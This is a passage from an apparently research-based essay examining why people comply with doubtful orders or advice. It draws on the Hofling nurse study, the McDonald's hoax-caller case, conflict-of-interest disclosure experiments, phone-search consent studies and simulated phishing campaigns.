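Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses who had never met him and did not know about the experiment. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

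Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give it. The pills were sugar. A hidden observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient, so one or two might still have changed their minds at the bedside.

The researchers interviewed each nurse within about 30 minutes. About half of the 21 had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose must be safe if a doctor ordered it. Only one nurse had asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

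On these accounts, hardly any of the nurses suspected the order. Those who noticed that the dose was odd explained it away, much as Troy Hunt did when his password manager failed to fill in his password. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that nurses would follow a dangerous order from a stranger than that they would follow one they doubted.

The interviews may have missed some doubts, because a nurse who had noticed the overdose and worried about it would have had to admit knowingly putting a patient at risk. It was much less damaging to say "I assumed the doctor knew best." But the nurses had some basis for that assumption. They knew only what the label said about Astroten, and a doctor might have had a reason for the dose that they didn't know. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused, so a telephone order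 was a weak sign that something was wrong, even though it broke the rules.

The researchers also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All the students and ten of the graduates said they would refuse. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, several of the investigators hadn't expected many nurses to comply either.

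On the questionnaire, 31 of 33 respondents said they would refuse the order, but only one of the 22 nurses on the wards refused it. Some nurses probably overestimate their own courage, but other differences could also explain the gap. The respondents were mostly students, had no impatient doctor on the line, and presumably read about the excessive dose as part of the description. Many of the nurses on the wards never noticed that the dose was excessive. A nurse could truthfully say that she would refuse an overdose and still give one by mistake.

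### A familiar drug and colleagues to ask

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson reported a similar experiment with the opposite result. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, and only two prepared to give it. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Someone using the name of a real doctor they knew |
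| Drug | Invented, and not on the stock list | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues | The trial ended if a nurse began to contact another professional | Nurses could consult freely |
| Year of publication | 1966 | 1977 |
| Prepared to give the drug | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Both samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Using a familiar doctor's name is unlikely to explain it, because nurses had less reason to distrust a doctor they knew. The name could have reduced obedience only if they found him easier to question. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the two papers, and neither experiment can rule that out.

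The familiar drug and the chance to ask colleagues are better explanations for the fall in compliance. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does to a patient can rely on that knowledge, instead of weighing the label on an unfamiliar drug against a doctor's training. A nurse who is unsure can ask someone nearby, which takes less nerve than telling a doctor he is wrong. Rank and Jacobson credited both factors. JoVE attributes the fall to discussion with others, but the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the drug. Separating them would take four sets of calls, one for each combination of a familiar or unfamiliar drug, with or without colleagues to ask.

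Hofling's order also had more warning signs, since it came from a stranger and was for an unlisted drug, yet far more nurses followed it. Adding warning signs doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Knowing enough to see why the order was dangerous seems to have protected the nurses better.

People can follow a wrong order even when they have colleagues to consult. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 teams an incorrect drug order while they were resuscitating a child, and half the teams followed it. Simply Psychology considers this study the most trustworthy evidence on whether clinicians follow such orders. The teams that obeyed were less likely to have challenged the order effectively among themselves, and the actor had tended to behave more hierarchically towards them.

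Colleagues can also spread a mistake, so a second opinion is worth much less if the person giving it has copied the first. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes a simulation in which most medical trainees put a needle into the wrong part of a knee after seeing needle holes there. In another, most medical and nursing students reported false vital signs after hearing others give the same values.

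### Responsibility for a harmful order

*When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders* (Krackow and Blass, 1995) reports a survey that comes closer to compliance despite suspicion, because it covered orders that nurses had thought might harm a patient. The researchers sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or refused such an order. According to JoVE, nurses who refused felt more personally responsible than those who complied.

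This could mean that feeling responsible leads nurses to refuse. Or nurses who obeyed may have decided later that the doctor was responsible, which is more comfortable to believe after doing something they thought harmful.

The compliance threshold shows how passing on responsibility could matter. Suppose a nurse considers only the trouble she might get into. A row with the doctor for refusing a correct order counts as 5, and the blame for giving an overdose counts as 10. If refusing costs nothing otherwise, she should comply only if she thinks the chance that the order is correct is above

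10 / (5 + 10) ≈ 67%

If the doctor promises to sign for the drug, the nurse's share of the blame falls to 1. The threshold then falls to 1/6, or about 17%, even though the patient is in as much danger as before.

Most nurses presumably care about the patient too, which makes L much larger and raises the threshold again. Dr Smith's promise to sign may have made some of Hofling's nurses feel less responsible, but nobody asked them about responsibility, and half of them hadn't noticed that the dose was too high.

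### Telephone calls from a false policeman

Between 1994 and 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants across the United States and persuaded managers to search their employees. The Kentucky appeal judge Acree (2009) writes in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* that the man succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. The lawsuit concerned a call on 9 April 2004 to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky.

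The caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that an employee had stolen a purse. He gave a description that she thought fitted Louise Ogborn, who was 18. At his instruction, Summers called Ogborn into the office and told her she could either be searched there or be arrested and searched at the police station. Ogborn emptied her pockets and gave up her car keys and phone. The caller then had Ogborn remove her clothes a few at a time, and Summers took them out of the room. Another assistant manager gave Ogborn an apron.

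Next the caller wanted a man to guard Ogborn. Summers fetched a cook, Jason Bradley, who spoke to the caller, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller then suggested Summers's fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work at the restaurant. Nix followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted Ogborn.

Asking someone accused of theft to empty her pockets is not very strange. Each later request went only a little further than the one before, so Summers had no obvious point to stop, and stopping would have meant asking herself why she had agreed to the previous step. Milgram's volunteers faced a similar difficulty as they moved up the row of switches. The early requests also made it harder for Ogborn to resist the later ones, because by the time the demands became plainly abusive, she had no phone, keys or clothes.

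If this gradual build-up matters, people who arrive late should find it easier to refuse. Bradley refused, and so did Thomas Simms, a maintenance worker whom Summers brought in after Nix had left. Neither had taken part in the earlier steps. But Nix also arrived late, and he did far more than Summers had. He may have gone through a build-up of his own during those two hours, or he may have had motives besides obedience. He testified that he thought he was following an officer's orders, but he also pleaded guilty to sexual abuse. Soon after leaving, he reportedly told a friend that he had done something terribly bad, which would mean he recognised that his actions were wrong before anyone told him the caller was not a policeman.

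The experts in the case agreed that such events happened because people have a strong instinct to obey apparent authority. This is plausible for Summers, but Bradley and Simms heard the same voice and refused. Acree points out that McDonald's also trained its staff to cooperate with the police, which gave them a more ordinary reason to obey.

The company said it had warned them about hoaxes. Its manual, quoted in ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, told staff never to search an employee or customer and said that no legitimate police force would ask them to. A manager who knew this wouldn't have needed to know whether the caller was a policeman, because the request was improper either way. Similarly, a nurse could confirm that Dr Smith was a real doctor and still give a patient too much of a drug.

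None of the Mount Washington employees who spoke to ABC News for *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) remembered seeing the warning. The court found enough evidence to conclude that McDonald's management had deliberately chosen not to train or warn restaurant staff. A warning isn't always enough, though. In 2003, an assistant manager at an Applebee's in Iowa obeyed a hoax caller about a month after reading a company memo on such calls. He told police he had forgotten the memo.

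### Why one refusal ended the call and another did not

Bradley refused to take part, but the abuse continued. He told Summers that what was happening was unacceptable, but people can object to a real police investigation too, so she could hear his objection and still believe the caller. Bradley also didn't call the police or another manager, so she received no new information about who was on the phone.

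Simms also refused, and he told Summers what the caller wanted him to do. According to ABC News, she was taken aback and rang the store manager, Lisa Siddons, who the caller had claimed was on another line the whole time. Siddons said she had been asleep, and Summers then realised that the call was a hoax.

Summers's call to Siddons was an independent check that she could have made hours earlier. The caller's claim that Siddons was already on the line probably made it seem unnecessary, but the lie was risky because one phone call could disprove it. The restaurant was busy, and Summers kept leaving the office to help run it, which gave her less time to think but also many chances to use another phone.

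In Acree's account, Simms and several other employees worked out together that the call was a fraud, and someone contacted Siddons only after it had ended. In the other account, a check revealed the fraud. In both, the fraud began to fail when someone who had not taken part in the earlier steps spoke to the caller.

Other people also interrupted some of the earlier hoaxes. At a pizza parlour in Idaho, a colleague walked in and confronted the caller, who hung up. At a Florida supermarket, the search ended when another manager came into the office for some keys. These cases can't show how often a second person helps, especially since staff who hung up at once had less to report. But they fit with Milgram's experiments. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) found that group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that influenced whether people in those experiments went on to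 the maximum shock.

### What Summers and Ogborn said they believed

Summers told ABC News, "I honestly thought he was a police officer." She said she had never second-guessed what he asked. If that is true, her case is not an example of complying despite suspicion.

She had strong reasons to say so, because admitting that she had doubted the caller would have weakened both her criminal defence and her lawsuit against McDonald's. McDonald's had fired her, and prosecutors had charged her with unlawful imprisonment. She entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. She also sued McDonald's for the distress of discovering that it had left her open to a hoax. A jury awarded her $1.1 million, which the appeal court cut to $500,000.

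The court's description of her as an "unwitting accomplice" adds little independent support. The appeal judges were deciding whether her claim should have gone to the jury, so they had to accept the evidence in her favour as true and could not assess her credibility. Her behaviour is somewhat better evidence, because someone who suspected a hoax would be unlikely to involve her own fiancé or leave him alone with a naked employee. But an uneasy manager might also want someone else to take over, and the surveillance video doesn't show what she was thinking.

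Ogborn's case is closer to compliance without private acceptance. She knew she hadn't stolen anything, said so, and repeatedly objected to the search, but submitted to it. McDonald's argued that she had stayed voluntarily to clear her name and keep her job. The court disagreed, because she had been threatened with arrest, her clothes and belongings had been taken, she believed the door was locked, and someone was always between her and the door. She risked harm by refusing, whether or not the policeman was real.

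It is less clear whether she doubted the caller. She said she trusted her manager to do what was right. She also said she asked Summers to call the police, which Summers denied. If she did ask, she may have suspected him, or she may have believed him and hoped that an officer in the room would stop it.

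## Advice that people trusted less and followed more

Hofling's nurses said that doctors became annoyed when a nurse refused an order, and some of Milgram's volunteers dreaded seeming rude. But people in both experiments may also have obeyed because they trusted the person in charge, so it is hard to tell how much the awkwardness of refusing mattered. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) separated trust from this awkwardness. Participants had an adviser with a reason to mislead them and could see for themselves that the advice was bad. The researchers recorded both how much participants trusted the advice and whether they took it.

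### The worse of two lotteries

For the first of six experiments, the researchers recruited 240 members of the public at a research truck in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a chooser. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries, both settled by rolling a die. Lottery A offered a $20 voucher, two $5 vouchers, and some sweets and cola. Lottery B offered three $5 vouchers with similar sweets and cola. In a pre-test without advisers, 98% of people preferred A.

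The adviser studied the prizes, wrote down a recommendation, handed it to the chooser and watched the chooser decide. In 93 of the 120 pairs, the adviser would win a roll of the die only if the chooser picked die B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this by copying out a statement that ended "it is in my interest that you choose die B". The others had to keep it secret. Choosers in both groups saw the full list of prizes.

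Most of the 93 advisers recommended B. Among the choosers who got that advice, 53% took B when the adviser hid the conflict of interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. When advisers had no conflict, 93% of choosers took A.

Choosers then answered questions away from the adviser, on scales from 1 to 5. Disclosure lowered their trust, measured as agreement that the adviser had put their interests first, from an average of 3.35 to 2.86. It also raised two measures of pressure by about half a point each. These were how much choosers wanted to help the adviser by following the advice, and how uncomfortable it was, or would have been, to turn it down.

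### A disclosure that sounds like a request

The researchers call their explanation the panhandler effect, after people who cross the street to avoid a beggar. They would probably give if asked, but would rather not be asked. An adviser who says "I gain if you choose B" may mean it as a warning, but it sounds a lot like "please choose B". Anyone who then chooses A knowingly denies a stranger a prize while the stranger watches.

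Choosers who knew about the conflict were less pleased with their choice than those who didn't, which is some evidence against the simpler explanation that they took B out of kindness. A generous person might have been glad to take B, since, counting only the vouchers, it cost the chooser $2.50 on average and gave the adviser a roll worth about $5. The later experiments are better evidence, because several changed how choosers learned of the conflict, or who was watching, without changing what the adviser stood to gain.

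| Experiment | Situation | Took the worse lottery when advised to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflict hidden | 53% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 81% |
| 2 (larger prizes) | Conflict hidden | 36% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 82% |
| 3 | Researchers disclosed it in a private note | 52% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 84% |
| 4 | Private note, adviser unaware of it | 47% |
| | Private note, adviser aware of it | 72% |
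| | Adviser disclosed it | 92% |
| 5 | Conflict hidden, chose alone | 15% |
| | Adviser disclosed it, chose alone | 59% |
| | Conflict hidden, chose in front of adviser | 28% |
| | Adviser disclosed it, chose in front of adviser | 88% |
| | The same people, after the adviser left | 50% |
| 6 (adviser knew more about the prizes) | Conflict hidden | 64% |
| | Adviser disclosed it | 87% |

The fourth experiment shows most clearly that compliance can vary while trust stays the same. All the choosers knew about the conflict, and their trust in the advice was about equally low in all three groups. Yet compliance ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on who had told them about the conflict and whether the adviser knew they had been told. A chooser whose adviser didn't know about the note could reject the advice without seeming to reject the adviser.

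People found it easier to refuse bad advice when they heard about the adviser's conflict of interest from someone else, when the adviser didn't know they had heard, when they decided in private, or when they had a chance to change their minds. Some may also have taken a note from the researchers marked "private" as a hint that a sensible person would ignore the adviser. Sah and colleagues reply that trust was no lower among the people who received one.

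Kindness probably still played a part. Even when choosing alone, 59% of participants took the worse lottery after the conflict of interest was disclosed, compared with 15% when it was hidden. The researchers attribute this to lingering pressure from the adviser, but participants could equally have been doing a stranger a small favour.

### Whether the people who complied were the ones who distrusted

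Average trust fell and average compliance rose, but this doesn't prove that the same people distrusted the advice and took it. In the first experiment, 29 of the 36 choosers who heard a disclosure took B, and they could have been more trusting than the seven who refused. If those seven all gave the lowest possible trust score, the 29 would have averaged 3.3, slightly above the middle of the scale.

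The fifth experiment rules this out. The 46 choosers' trust after disclosure averaged only 1.67, and 34 of them initially took the worse lottery. Even if the other 12 all gave the lowest possible score, the 34 averaged at most about 1.9. As a group, they followed the advice without believing that the adviser had put their interests first.

Choosers rated their trust after deciding, so some may have given the adviser a low score because they regretted their choice. If regret explained the low scores, trust should have been lowest where most people took the worse lottery, but in the third and fourth experiments it wasn't. The ratings of pressure are less reliable than the ratings of trust, because someone who has just picked the worse lottery may say "I wanted to help" to make sense of the choice. The changes in behaviour are therefore better evidence of pressure than the questionnaire.

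In the fifth experiment, 21 people picked B in front of an adviser who disclosed the conflict, and nine of them switched once the adviser left. Nobody switched when the conflict was hidden. The experiment shows directly that some people chose differently when the adviser was present than when they were alone. But participants had known from the start that they could revise their choice, so they lost nothing by picking B at first, and some may have planned to switch all along.

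### The fear of implying dishonesty

Wanting to help the adviser is a weaker motive with doctors, since few patients feel they owe their doctor extra income, but patients may still worry about causing offence. Once a doctor mentions earning a fee from a treatment, turning it down may suggest that the patient thinks the doctor is corrupt, whereas before it could have meant many things, such as a dislike of risk. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain call this worry "insinuation anxiety" and tested it in four experiments published in 2019.

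*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people imagined being a patient with arthritis and heard a recorded doctor recommend a clinical trial. Some also heard him say that the drug's manufacturer would pay him a referral fee. Those people trusted him less, and worried more that if they said no, he would think they considered him biased.

They were no more willing to join the trial, however, and in two similar experiments disclosure made people less willing to follow the doctor's advice, possibly because the doctor was imaginary and could not be offended. So the researchers also sent a man in business clothes to survey more than 250 ferry passengers travelling between Connecticut and Long Island. He offered them either $5 in cash or a lottery ticket worth slightly less on average. Without any recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. This rose to 20% when he recommended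 it, and to 42% when he also admitted that he would get a small bonus, although they trusted him less.

On the ferry, disclosure doubled compliance but raised insinuation anxiety only slightly, and that rise fell just short of statistical significance. The increase in compliance came almost entirely from women, 47% of whom took the lottery after disclosure, compared with 15% without it. Among men the figures were 29% and 32%. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and they used only one adviser, so it may reflect something about him as much as about women in general. The four experiments are fairly good evidence that people feel this anxiety, but weaker evidence that it makes them comply.

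### Handing over an unlocked phone

Refusing can be hard even when nobody has mentioned a bonus. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns studied how free people feel to refuse when police ask to search them. They invited students to a laboratory, where an experimenter, also a student, asked each one to unlock their phone and hand it over. The only explanation was that the experimenter needed to take it out of the room "to check for some things".

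Of 103 students asked to hand over their phones, 100 did. Another group read the same request in the same laboratory, with the same experimenter, but only had to say what they would do. About 28% said they would hand over the phone, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between Hofling's nurses and the people who answered a questionnaire about them, because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two groups and gave both the same information. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, found a similar gap when the experimenter asked to read people's browsing history: 92% agreed, while 27% had predicted they would. The gap also appeared with bag searches, in a more representative sample, and when people could earn money for accurate predictions.

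Few of the students seem to have been suspicious. In the first experiment, 56 handed over the phone without hesitating, and only two voiced unease or objected. They were in a university laboratory, where they could reasonably assume nobody would steal their data, and the experimenter brought the phone straight back. So the 97% compliance rate mostly measures how readily people go along with an odd request from someone they have little reason to fear.

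A second experiment comes closer to showing compliance despite doubt. This time, a few minutes after the real request, the researchers also asked the people who had faced it what a reasonable person would do. Of the 91 who had handed over their phones, 17 said that a reasonable person would have refused.

The second experiment also tested a warning. The experimenter told half the students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Of these students, 81% said they could have refused without penalty, compared with 30% of those who heard no warning. But 83% still handed over their phones, compared with 90% without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sommers and Bohns conclude that such warnings fail because people already have the information they need and their difficulty is social. However, with only about 50 people in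 each group, the experiment could not reliably detect a drop in compliance of even 20 percentage points.

The researchers offer three explanations for the high compliance: deference to authority, the wish not to offend, and habit, since people are used to agreeing to polite requests that come with a reason. The experimenters were students in everyday clothes, which makes authority less likely to be the main cause. Bohns and other researchers have found that people agree to requests less often by email or flyer than in person. This fits the wish not to offend, although an email is also easier to overlook.

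### Experiments that found less

The lottery and ferry experiments come from one group of researchers, and other studies of disclosure have had mixed results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that mistrust was as common with disclosure as without it. If disclosure does not reduce trust, it cannot leave people following advice they trust less.

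*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, lists a 2019 replication by Sah of an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore on how disclosure affects advisers and the people they advise. Like the original, the replication found little or no effect on the people receiving advice, who did not become less accurate or discount the advice more. This is a reason to doubt that disclosure always changes what people do with advice, though the study did not test the panhandler effect.

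Real patients reacted even less. Sah describes a Cleveland Clinic trial of about 1,900 patients, in which some received a letter before their appointment if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. The letters made patients more aware of these ties but had no detectable effect on trust or missed appointments. A sick person may have good reason to keep trusting a doctor who would be hard to replace. The hospital sent the disclosure itself, following advice from the lottery experiments, so the trial could not show what happens when a doctor discloses in person.

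Disclosing a bias can also increase compliance by increasing trust. Some surgeons tell men with prostate cancer that, as surgeons, they are biased towards surgery. In more than 250 recorded consultations, 71% of the men whose surgeons said this went on to have surgery, compared with 26% of the others. Those surgeons may have differed in other ways, but in a randomised experiment with videos of an actor, the same admission raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%. The men who heard it trusted the surgeon's expertise more. As in the lottery experiments, more people took the advice after hearing of a bias, but these men seem to have privately accepted the advice.

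People who distrust an adviser may also leave. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020), disclosure made people want to change advisers even when the advice was good. Choosers in the lottery experiments had no other adviser, and most had to answer on the spot. The panhandler effect is probably strongest in situations like that, where the adviser is present, has openly asked for something, and will see the answer.

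### Small stakes and open motives

The most obvious difference between a fraud and these lotteries is how much it costs to comply. Choosing the worse lottery cost people an average of $2.50 in vouchers in the first experiment and $5 in the second, so a little embarrassment, which counts towards the cost of refusal (c in the compliance threshold), could easily outweigh the loss. Sah and colleagues point out that compliance after disclosure stayed just as high when the stakes doubled. They also cite research on games about sharing money, where raising the sum from $10 to $100 often made little difference, though some studies found that larger stakes mattered. These results are weak evidence about how someone would decide whether to send a stranger $50,000, because few people would pay that much to avoid an awkward moment.

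Embarrassment seems more likely to matter early in a fraud, when the caller asks only for a few minutes or a small fee. The phone experiment suggests embarrassment could also matter when the caller wants information, because giving it away causes no immediate loss.

The lottery advisers were also open about what they wanted. Disclosure did not make choosers think the advisers less honest, so choosers distrusted their motives without suspecting a lie. A fraudster usually hides his motive, and his target often can't inspect the prizes. The panhandler effect should therefore be weak in a fake investment, where the fraudster claims to be doing the victim a favour. It fits romance fraud much better. When the man told Mrs M that his account was blocked and his son was ill, he was openly asking for help, and she would have had to refuse someone who seemed to be in trouble.

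Insinuation anxiety can arise without a disclosure of this kind. Asking a supposed bank official or a new partner for proof implies that he may be lying, which is a worse insult than calling a doctor biased. A fraudster can exploit this by acting hurt. But most fraudsters work by phone or message, and people find it easier to refuse someone who isn't in front of them. In the Chicago experiment with the invented government agency, nearly half the people who spoke to the agent by phone were sceptical and gave nothing, whereas only three of the 103 students asked in person for their phones refused. The groups also differed in age and in what they were asked for, so distance can explain only part of the gap.

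A fraudster can take away the conditions that made bad advice easier to refuse. Cowles's callers stayed on the line, so she never got to decide alone. A bank that holds a payment gives the customer a chance to reconsider, as the fifth lottery experiment did. But the advisers in that experiment had left before anyone changed their mind, while a fraudster can keep sending messages throughout the delay.

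## Phishing experiments that compared what people noticed with what they did

People usually have to reject an adviser's suggestion face to face, but they can delete a phishing email in private. Many still click on the links. Researchers can count them precisely by sending harmless imitations and logging who responds. The logs don't record what people thought, so a few studies have also asked recipients what they noticed.

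### Trusting the name on an email

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target. For *When Trust Overrides Caution*, Lukins, Chitare and colleagues (2025) sent a spear-phishing email to 20 adults aged 18 to 25 and 21 aged 65 or over. The email led to a fake website, where 65% of the younger group and 90% of the older group entered personal information. Some participants had noticed signs of a scam but dismissed them because they trusted the apparent sender and didn't believe a criminal could impersonate someone they knew.

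The researchers conclude that trust in a person can override suspicion, but in some cases it may have stopped suspicion from forming. Someone who notices an odd phrase but is sure the email came from the friend named on it will decide that the friend wrote oddly. Troy Hunt explained away his missing password in much the same way. People who trust the name misunderstand how email works, since a criminal can put any name at the top of a message. Correcting that misunderstanding might help them more than teaching them to spot further warning signs, because they had already noticed some. Others may still have had doubts as they typed. Only about 32 people entered their details, so neither group can be large.

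### Party photographs from a stranger

In January 2014, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent 1,255 people, mostly German university students, a message about a New Year's Eve party (*Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, 2017). The message offered a link to pictures and asked the recipient not to share them with anyone who hadn't been there. The researchers had invented the party and the senders, and the link began with a string of numbers instead of a website's name. Anyone who clicked saw an "access denied" page.

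Of the 975 people who received the message by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% of the 280 who received it on Facebook. The researchers had not assigned people to email or Facebook at random. In an earlier experiment by the same group, more people clicked by email (56%) than on Facebook (38%). The message in that experiment greeted people by their first names, which the researchers think made the email more convincing.

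Later they surveyed the recipients, and 117 people who said they had clicked explained why. Some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for clicking | Share |
|---|---|
| Curious about the pictures | 34% |
| The message fitted their New Year's Eve | 27% |
| Wanted to find out what lay behind the message | 18% |
| Knew the sender, or thought they might | 16% |
| Trusted their software or the university's network to protect them | 11% |
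| Afraid that a stranger had pictures of them | 7% |
| Clicked without thinking | 3% |

The curious group knew that the pictures couldn't be meant for them but wanted to see them. For the most part, this probably wasn't compliance despite suspicion, because someone who thinks a stranger has sent private photographs to the wrong address believes that the photographs exist and that the message is an honest mistake.

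One participant in the fear group is a much clearer case. This person felt unsafe about clicking but was more afraid that a stranger might have the pictures. As with Cowles, a frightening possibility outweighed the doubt, but here the participant imagined most of the threat, since the message didn't say who was in the photographs.

People who trusted their software could also click despite strong doubts. One participant said, "I knew that my Kaspersky will protect me," referring to an antivirus program. Suppose that seeing the pictures is worth 1 to someone and the loss from an infected computer, L, is 50. Ignoring any harm from refusing, the compliance threshold is 50/51, so they should click only if they are at least 98% sure that the message is genuine. If they believe that the antivirus program will stop 99 out of 100 attacks, L falls to 0.5 and the threshold falls to a third. They could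 then reasonably click even if they thought the message was probably malicious, as long as they were right about the software.

Half of the 502 people who said they hadn't clicked mentioned suspecting fraud. But the survey can't show how many of the clickers had been suspicious too. The clickers were asked why they had clicked, and someone who had doubts but clicked out of curiosity would naturally answer "curiosity".

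The survey also undercounted clickers. The logs recorded 313 clicks, and 57% of all recipients answered the survey. If clickers had responded at that rate, about 180 would have taken part, but only 117 people said they had clicked. The rest may have forgotten, preferred not to admit it, or ignored the survey.

### Emails that fit the job

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, reached a similar finding about context using more than four years of data from a real workplace. *You've Been Phished!* (2018) reported that employees were more likely to click when an email's premise matched their work responsibilities. They worried about failing to respond to something that was part of their job.

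A good fit can make the email more believable, which raises p. It can also make the consequences of ignoring a genuine email more serious, which raises G and so lowers the compliance threshold. An accounts clerk who receives an unexpected invoice may open the attachment because they have no doubts about it, or because they have doubts but worry more about leaving a supplier unpaid. Researchers who only count clicks can't tell which reason applied.

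Advice to be suspicious is hard to follow in such a job. Benenson and colleagues point out that employees who become wary of invoices may delay or miss real ones, and that people who must process email quickly are likely to disregard the advice. Attackers can also now tailor messages cheaply. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, to write emails for an experiment with 7,700 participants. The automated process began with a web search for each person's email address.

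### Fourteen employees at their desks

*The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023) came closest to recording thoughts and actions together. Distler watched 14 employees of a European university by webcam for an hour and told them she was studying how people use technology at work. After 55 minutes, each received an email that seemed to come from their supervisor or a professor they worked with, asking them to check that they could log in to a website. Five minutes later, she came to interview them.

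Four people clicked. Three said they had clicked automatically, and Distler had seen them react almost at once. One of the three was waiting for an email about a new departmental website. The fourth was confused about which website the email meant, but then imagined it might be one where staff had to create a profile.

The other ten became suspicious and did not click. Some noticed that the professor had written in the wrong language or used their full name instead of a nickname. Others wondered why someone in the same building hadn't come to ask in person. Most looked at the sender's address, which differed slightly from the real one, only after something else had bothered them. When in doubt, people mainly asked a colleague or went to the website through a link they had used before, both of which are independent checks. One person used a weaker check, pasting the visible text of the link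 into a search engine, but a link can display one address and lead to another.

Nobody in this experiment seems to have clicked despite being suspicious, but the sample is too small to show that people rarely do. If a quarter of suspicious people normally clicked, about one in 18 groups of ten would still have no clickers. Participants also knew someone was watching them, which may have made them more careful.

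Participants explained their thoughts after learning that the email was fake, so hindsight could have made those who hadn't clicked remember stronger doubts than they had at the time. Hindsight is less of a problem for the three who clicked automatically, because the video supports their accounts. They had no suspicion to override and hardly any time to form one.

Only 3% of the clickers in the party-photograph study said they had clicked without thinking, compared with three of the four clickers here. People may have responded faster here because the request came from a supervisor. People asked some time later why they clicked may also feel that they need to give a reason, and "curiosity" sounds more sensible than "no idea", so the true share of automatic clicks in the earlier study could have been well above 3%.

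### Clicking on an email already recognised as fake

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and interviewed 25 of them. One interviewee said they were "100% sure" that two of the emails were bad, "but I opened it anyway". This describes opening an email, which is different from following a link, and the employee may have felt surer afterwards than at the time. The researchers quote the remark to illustrate how little some employees worried about failing a test.

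An employee who recognises a phishing email as a company test has little to lose by clicking. Like Milgram's volunteers who suspected that the shocks were fake, they can go along with the request because they doubt that it is real. Distler cites researchers who think that some people also click on such tests out of curiosity, or to boycott the training. Simulated phishing may therefore produce knowing compliance that would be much rarer in a real attack.

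Most of the interviewees who had repeatedly fallen for the emails described behaving more like Distler's automatic clickers. They knew the usual warning signs but said they had too much email to look for them. One had clicked in all three tests and described the thought process as "ah, mail? Ah, link?"

Other people click because they are suspicious and want to inspect the website. This is a poor check, since the attacker designed the website and visiting it can sometimes infect a computer. But a click doesn't prove that someone believed the email, so the Swiss researchers counted a test as failed only when someone submitted login details. Even that measure can include people who weren't fooled, because the company did not record what people typed, and a suspicious employee could have entered a false password to see what happened.

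### A warning at the top of the email

Asking people about their doubts is difficult, but researchers can try to create doubts and see what changes. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months from July 2019. At least once, 32.1% of employees clicked, and 25.4% did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

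A third of the employees saw no warning on these emails. Another third saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and the rest saw a longer warning with reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address. Each group received about 39,000 emails.

| Warning | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 |

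The warnings cut clicks from 10% of emails to under 4%. The small difference between the short and detailed warnings was not statistically significant. A prompt to be careful seems to have helped much more than an explanation. This fits truth-default theory, which holds that people need a prompt to consider deception.

Employees still performed 1,891 dangerous actions on emails that carried a warning. These are the experiment's most likely cases of people complying despite suspicion, but nobody knows how many of the employees had read the warning. Some may have skipped it, as many bank customers do, and others may have read it and decided it was wrong.

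The experiment probably overstates how well such warnings would work in everyday use. The company put them only on its own simulated phishing emails, so every warning was correct. Some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter flags some legitimate emails too, so its warnings would be easier to dismiss. These employees also had no fraudster on the phone telling them to ignore the warning.

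### Training people after they click

Many companies use embedded training, which shows employees a page explaining their mistake immediately after they fall for a simulated phishing email. In the same 15-month experiment, half the employees received this training, and it seems to have made them more susceptible to phishing. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half, and performed dangerous actions 27% more often.

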